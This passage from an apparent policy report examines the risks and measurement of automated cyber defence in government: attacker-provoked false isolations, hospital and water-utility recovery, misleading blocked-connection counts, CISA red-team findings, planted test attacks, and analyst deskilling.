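Attackers can also provoke a defensive response. If a system blocks addresses that look hostile or locks accounts after suspicious activity, an attacker can shut out legitimate users by making them look hostile.

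An attacker who provokes mistaken isolations can reverse the result of the earlier calculation for office laptops, in which a mistaken isolation did 1 unit of harm and a neglected intruder did 20. Suppose a detector isolates 20 laptops a day and half of them contain an intruder. The agency prevents 200 units of harm and causes 10, so automatic isolation is worthwhile. If an attacker provokes another 500 mistaken isolations a day, the system causes 510 units of harm and still prevents only 200.

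An agency can limit the damage from the software's mistakes by allowing it to isolate no more than, say, 30 laptops a day before a person takes over. But if a real attack spread to more than 30 laptops, the rest would stay connected until that person acted. An attacker could also use up the limit beforehand by triggering false alarms. The limit therefore works only if somebody is on duty to respond when the software reaches it.

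#### Power, water and hospitals

Tully and colleagues note that medical errors are more likely when hospitals work without their computer systems, and that hospitals often prepare poorly for doing so. The CrowdStrike failure gives some idea of what could happen if an automatic response mistakenly isolated many hospital computers at once, although the isolation would be easier to reverse if it left the computers running.

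Recovery also takes longer where equipment is spread out. Suppose a water company must send someone to repair a computer at each of its 200 pumping stations, and each visit takes two hours including travel. Ten technicians would need 40 hours each, or five working days. Where a few stations serve most customers, the company can restore those first, but only if it has decided the order beforehand.

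Some attackers want to cause disruption, as US agencies believe Volt Typhoon does. Such attackers might not need to control a pump if they could provoke the defence into disconnecting the computer that runs it.

Slow containment also harms the public, so hospitals and utilities can't avoid the problem by rejecting automation. The six national agencies that want a person to approve high-risk actions also advise organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency, according to Cybersecurity Dive. At a power station or hospital, the approver should know the equipment as well as the network, and must be reachable at night. Otherwise, waiting for approval gives an intruder the time that automation was meant to deny them.

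A narrower automatic response often does less harm than waiting. If an intruder reaches a water company's office network, software could automatically disconnect the offices from the plant while leaving the plant's controllers connected to each other. Managers would lose their remote view of the plant, but the pumps would keep running while a person decided what to do next. This works only if the plant can run for some hours without the office systems. The manual procedures that GAO proposes as a fallback serve the same purpose, and operators can test their own by disconnecting the link during a planned exercise.

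## How a government could tell that its automated defence is failing

The CrowdStrike failure was obvious at once, but a detector that has stopped recognising attacks gives no clear sign that it is failing. Staff see few alerts, just as they would if nobody were attacking the network, so they may develop false confidence in the defence.

### Missed attacks leave no record

An agency can count the attacks it caught but not those that nobody noticed, so it can't work out its detection rate. If its records show that it caught 40 intrusions in a year, its detection rate could have been 91 per cent, with four others getting past, or 40 per cent, with 60 getting past.

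Precision is much easier to measure, because analysts learn which alerts were real by investigating them. Agencies therefore tend to watch precision, workload and speed, and all three can improve while protection gets worse. The detector in the earlier example raises 99 real alerts and 10,000 false ones a day. If engineers raised its threshold until it produced only 50 real alerts and 500 false ones, precision would rise from 1 to 9 per cent and the workload would fall by about 95 per cent. Analysts would also reach each alert sooner, but the detector would miss about half of the attacks it used to catch.

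Netresec's *Stop Feeding the SOC Garbage* (2026) argues that AI can rank, connect and summarise the alerts it receives but can't recover activity that no tool detected. Netresec sells network monitoring products, so it has a commercial interest in the argument, but the logic is sound.

### Why blocked connections are a poor measure

HSToday's *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Releases 2025 Year in Review* reports that in 2025 CISA stopped 2.62 billion malicious connections on federal civilian networks and 371 million in critical infrastructure. Madhu Gottumukkala, then the acting director, presented the review as "proof" of CISA's commitment and said its staff had delivered measurable results. An executive at Elastic, which sells security software, cited the same total in Federal News Network as a sign that agencies face more frequent and more powerful attacks. The total can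 be read as a sign of successful defence or of worsening attacks because, like Canada's counts of blocked events, it leaves out whatever got through.

A year earlier, CISA's *2024 Year in Review* reported 1.26 billion blocks in the 2024 fiscal year by its Protective DNS service, which stops federal computers from reaching addresses known to be malicious. The 2025 figure is about twice that, but CISA did not name the service behind it or specify a fiscal year, so the two totals may not cover the same things.

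Even on a like-for-like basis, a rising count of blocked connections would be ambiguous. CISA explained in the 2024 review that intruders generally try to contact a known server after compromising a victim. Some blocked connections therefore come from computers that are already compromised, where malicious software may keep trying to connect. At one attempt a minute, a single computer would produce 525,600 blocks in a year, and about 5,000 such computers could account for the entire federal total.

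Here is how a count could rise while protection falls, with invented figures.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious connections attempted | 1,000 million | 3,000 million |
| Blocked | 900 million | 2,100 million |
| Got through | 100 million | 900 million |
| Share blocked | 90% | 70% |

An agency that published only the blocked connections could announce that they had more than doubled. Nine times as many had got through.

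CISA publishes at least one figure with a denominator. According to its *Securing Federal Networks*, civilian agencies have fixed 99 per cent of the internet-facing flaws that CISA identified as known targets of attackers since the 2021 fiscal year. This is more useful than a raw count, but it covers only the flaws CISA found and includes late repairs without showing how long the flaws stayed open. At a federal agency that CISA tested in 2023, one known flaw went unrepaired for three months, and staff took more than two weeks to install the fix after the testers told them about it.

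### What GAO found in DHS's own records

A government also needs to know which of its defences use machine learning. DHS's first AI inventory, in 2022, listed 21 uses, two of them for cybersecurity. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that when GAO asked about those two, officials acknowledged that one was not AI. It was a tool that scored how far recipients could trust a shared sign of attack. DHS had reviewed entries before adding them, but had not checked whether they were AI.

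The remaining tool looks for personal information in threat reports so that CISA doesn't share that information unnecessarily. GAO compared CISA's management of the tool with 11 practices from GAO's framework for accountable AI. CISA had fully implemented four practices and had implemented five to lesser degrees. It had not implemented the last two, which were to document where the tool's development data came from and to assess whether those data were reliable.

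The tool in this audit doesn't detect intruders, so the audit can't show that CISA's intrusion detectors were badly managed. But the tool was the only AI system for cybersecurity on the department's public list, and seven of the 11 practices were incomplete. A detector that learns from network traffic would need those data checks even more, because attackers can influence the traffic.

GAO made eight recommendations and closed all of them as implemented between September 2024 and January 2025. DHS widened its review of inventory entries. CISA documented the data sources, defined who was responsible for the tool, and wrote procedures for testing and monitoring it. It also began tracking the number of detections, the rate of false detections and the time from detection to sharing.

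CISA also now regularly tests the tool on samples of personal information in a variety of name and number formats. Since CISA knows what the samples contain, it can count what the tool misses, which none of those three measures would reveal.

GAO found in 2026 that there was a lack of accepted criteria for assessing generative AI, which makes it harder to assess. GAO's options for policymakers include larger testing environments and checks on whether an AI security tool adds enough value to justify buying it. Until there are accepted criteria, an agency can apply the principle behind CISA's test and measure a defence against attacks that it knows took place.

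### What CISA's red teams found

A red team provides such attacks. Its members know exactly what they did and when, so they can compare it with what the defenders noticed. CISA runs these tests and occasionally publishes the results. The table covers five organisations.

| Organisation tested | Year published | What the defenders noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure organisation | 2023 | Nothing |
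| Large federal civilian agency | 2024 | Some of the testers' tools, but the security operations centre was not investigating after five months |
| Infrastructure organisation | 2024 | Much of the activity on Linux servers, after CISA reported how it got in, but little on Windows computers |
| Government organisation | 2026 | Alerts arrived, but staff did not act on them |
| Water organisation | 2026 | Three break-ins, which staff contained within 2, 10 and 20 minutes |

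Only the water organisation detected the initial break-in by itself. The first organisation in the table had what CISA (2023) called a "mature cyber posture", yet it noticed nothing even when the testers tried to provoke a response.

These five cases are not a fair sample. Outside the federal government, CISA tests organisations that ask to be tested, and it publishes few of the results, perhaps choosing those with the clearest lessons. The table is good evidence that defences can fail without their owners knowing, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

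#### The federal agency

In 2023, CISA tested a federal agency's defences without notice for about five months, and nobody detected the intrusion in that time. According to CISA, the testers got in through an unpatched flaw in a web server and, separately, through a phishing email. They gained control of the agency's Windows network and moved from there into another federal organisation. CISA then spent three months working with the agency's staff.

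The agency's software detected and quarantined several of the testers' tools, including the one that arrived by email, but staff didn't always review the resulting alerts each day. System administrators spent weeks investigating odd network behaviour without the security operations centre knowing. The defenders didn't monitor one common type of traffic because they believed their parent organisation did. A vendor could truthfully have reported that its product caught the malicious email attachment, even though the agency as a whole missed the intruder.

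A model of normal activity ought to have flagged the 8 gigabytes of data that a bug in the testers' own software sent across the network in one afternoon, but none of the defenders' tools did. After the defenders found one malicious program, they wrote rules that caught several similar ones but none of the testers' other six sets of tools.

The agency's earlier tests may have given it false confidence. Its defenders were used to catching internal red teams that relied on particular methods, and a new team using different methods evaded nearly all of their detection. An organisation that repeats the same test every year will get better at passing it, but may not get better at detecting other methods.

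#### The infrastructure organisation that caught a stolen key

In the test described in CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, published in November 2024, defenders noticed one compromise because somebody was using an administrator's login key at unusual times and for unusual durations. This is rare direct evidence that a model of normal behaviour can expose an intruder who uses genuine credentials. It doesn't show that machine learning was necessary, because the organisation had set the normal pattern beforehand, possibly by hand.

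The same organisation relied too heavily on software that watches individual computers and had too little protection on the network between them. Its own security team had already reported the flaw the testers used, but leaders had given the repair low priority. Defenders also found that a hidden access program on a web server was probably left over from earlier, authorised security research. Testing can leave a way in for attackers, so testers need to remove what they install and someone else needs to check that they have.

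#### Two organisations, two outcomes

In August 2026 CISA published the results of simultaneous tests that used similar methods on a government organisation and a water organisation. At the government organisation, the testers reached sensitive business systems and cloud services undetected. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) reports that they read the security team's email and saw that alerts about their activity were arriving but getting no response. The alerts were rated low and medium severity and were hidden among thousands of false positives, some of them rated higher.

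Staff eventually reviewed some of the real alerts but marked them as false positives because they couldn't work out who owned the affected system or what it did (Paganini, 2026, *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*). The organisation had several security operations centres that used different products and couldn't see one another's alerts. It also had no written procedure for escalating a doubtful case, so analysts waited.

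The water organisation's staff investigated the alerts and isolated all three computers within 20 minutes. To continue the test, the organisation's IT contacts gave the red team the access it would have had if nobody had noticed. The red team then took full control of the Windows network and reached the cloud services. Defenders stopped it again at a computer on the boundary with the industrial equipment.

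Starks's headline gives the water organisation a passing grade, which is fair for detection and fast containment but too generous for the rest of its defences. Once past the initial alarm, the testers got nearly as far as they did at the government organisation. An intruder who avoided that alarm might have got as far.

### Measuring between red-team tests

Red-team tests take months and skilled people, so most agencies can run them only occasionally. CISA's capacity to run them is also uncertain. Contractors, including red-team members, left in 2025, although the agency said it had not laid off its red team.

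Agencies can run smaller tests more often by planting artificial attacks, as *SAIBERSOC* proposes. Suppose staff plant 100 over a year, the software flags 80, and analysts recognise and act on 60. The detector's success rate on these tests is 80 per cent, but the whole defence's is 60 per cent. The second figure has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way from chance alone. If analysts recognised and acted on only 45 of 100 the next year, the agency would have good reason to think that its defence had deteriorated.

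A test with few planted attacks can make a defence look better than it is. If the defence catches all 20 of 20 planted attacks, it could still be missing up to 14 per cent of attacks of that kind, at 95 per cent confidence. If it caught all 300 of 300, that limit would fall to about 1 per cent.

Even if a detector catches 300 planted attacks, the result applies only to the kinds of attack that testers thought to plant. Zaro's detectors did far worse on unfamiliar kinds than on familiar ones. Testers should therefore change their methods regularly. Engineers should keep the planted attacks out of the detector's training data, or it will learn to recognise those particular attacks.

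#### Looking for intruders without an alert

Threat hunters search a network for intruders without waiting for an alarm. CISA says it can now do this across the civilian government without notice, using monitoring software on more than 920,000 devices at 51 agencies. It doesn't say how many hunts it has run or what they found.

Comparing alerts with the findings of threat hunters who haven't seen them could help an agency estimate its total number of intrusions. Suppose that in one year the alerts reveal 12 intrusions and the hunters find eight, four of which the alerts also revealed. The alerts caught half of the intrusions the hunters found, so a reasonable estimate is that they caught half of all intrusions, which implies about 24 in total. The agency knows of 16, so roughly eight are still undiscovered.

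Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. It works less well here, because an intruder who is good at avoiding alerts is probably good at avoiding hunters too. In that case, the real number of intrusions is higher than the estimate, and the real detection rate is lower. The estimate is also very rough with only eight intrusions to compare. But if hunters find several intruders that the detector missed, the agency learns that its detector is letting intruders through, which it could not learn by counting blocked connections.

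#### Learning from breaches

Reviews after a breach can reveal which sensor recorded the intruder and whether anyone dismissed the warning. Reviews of the SolarWinds attack found that, months earlier, some agencies had seen activity that proved to be an early sign of compromise. The government lacked the data to connect these events across agencies, so each one looked minor.

Many organisations also report how long intruders stayed before somebody found them. This figure is useful for a single case but misleading as an average, because it excludes intruders nobody has found yet. Suppose an agency has ten intruders, finds eight of them after ten days each, and doesn't find the other two for three years. Until it finds those two, it will report an average stay of ten days.

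### Losing the skill to check

Planted attacks, hunts and samples of closed alerts all depend on people who can recognise an attack without the machine's help. If software takes over most of the routine work, analysts get less practice at this and may lose the skill. This is a separate problem from automation bias, because even analysts who check a machine's answers carefully may be unable to find the right answer by themselves.

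Medicine is a close comparison, since doctors also search many harmless images for a few dangerous signs. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) reports on four Polish centres that had introduced software to spot growths in the bowel. In the three months before, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of examinations. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4 per cent in examinations the same centres did without the software. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients could explain part of the fall, but the change is large for such a short period.

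Some skills may fade faster than others. Casner and colleagues, in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation switched off. The pilots could still handle the aircraft fairly well but had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without the map display. Triage is mostly mental work, so if it follows the same pattern, analysts may remember how to use their tools long after they have become worse at interpreting what they find.

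Evidence from pilots and doctors applies only indirectly to security analysts. An agency could collect direct evidence by having each analyst spend one shift a month, about 5 per cent of working time, on unfiltered alerts that include planted attacks. If analysts caught fewer of these attacks over time, the manual procedures that GAO proposes as a fallback might not work when the agency needed them.

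CISA's work with the federal agency suggests that practice helps defenders. During the final three months, the testers withheld details such as file names and the computers they had entered, so that the defenders had to find the evidence themselves. CISA reported that response times measurably improved and that new detection methods uncovered techniques the defenders had previously missed. The agency was receiving weekly help from experts, though, and might not have kept up the improvement without it.

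### Publishing results without helping attackers

Agencies can reply that publishing detection results would help attackers choose their methods. If an agency announced that it caught 90 per cent of deceptive emails but only 10 per cent of stolen logins, attackers would know to use stolen logins. The test of the federal agency provides some support for this argument, because the testers could read the agency's detection rules from computers they had compromised, and they used those rules to avoid detection.

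Publishing only an overall detection rate reveals much less to attackers than publishing detailed test results. Attackers already know that some intrusions succeed, because governments disclose breaches. Learning that a defence catches 60 per cent of test attacks wouldn't tell them how to evade it, although a very low figure might encourage more of them to try. Governments could reduce that risk by pooling results across agencies. For example, CISA could report that 30 tested agencies detected 18 of 30 intrusions, with a typical delay of nine days, without naming the agencies.

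As two further safeguards, CISA doesn't name the organisations its red teams test, and it coordinates publication with them. Its report on the federal agency it tested in 2023 appeared in July 2024, after the agency had fixed several of the weaknesses. A government could make such a delay standard, and set a deadline for publication so that an embarrassing result can't stay secret indefinitely.

Some details should remain secret, such as results for each type of attack or the gaps in a particular network, but independent auditors and legislators can see them in private, as happened with GAO's audit of EINSTEIN. They could then confirm publicly that an agency had measured its detection rate and say whether the rate had risen or fallen since the last test. DHS could also add the date of the last independent test to each entry in its AI inventory. The executive order behind the inventory exempts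 classified and sensitive uses, so auditors would have to check some defensive tools separately.
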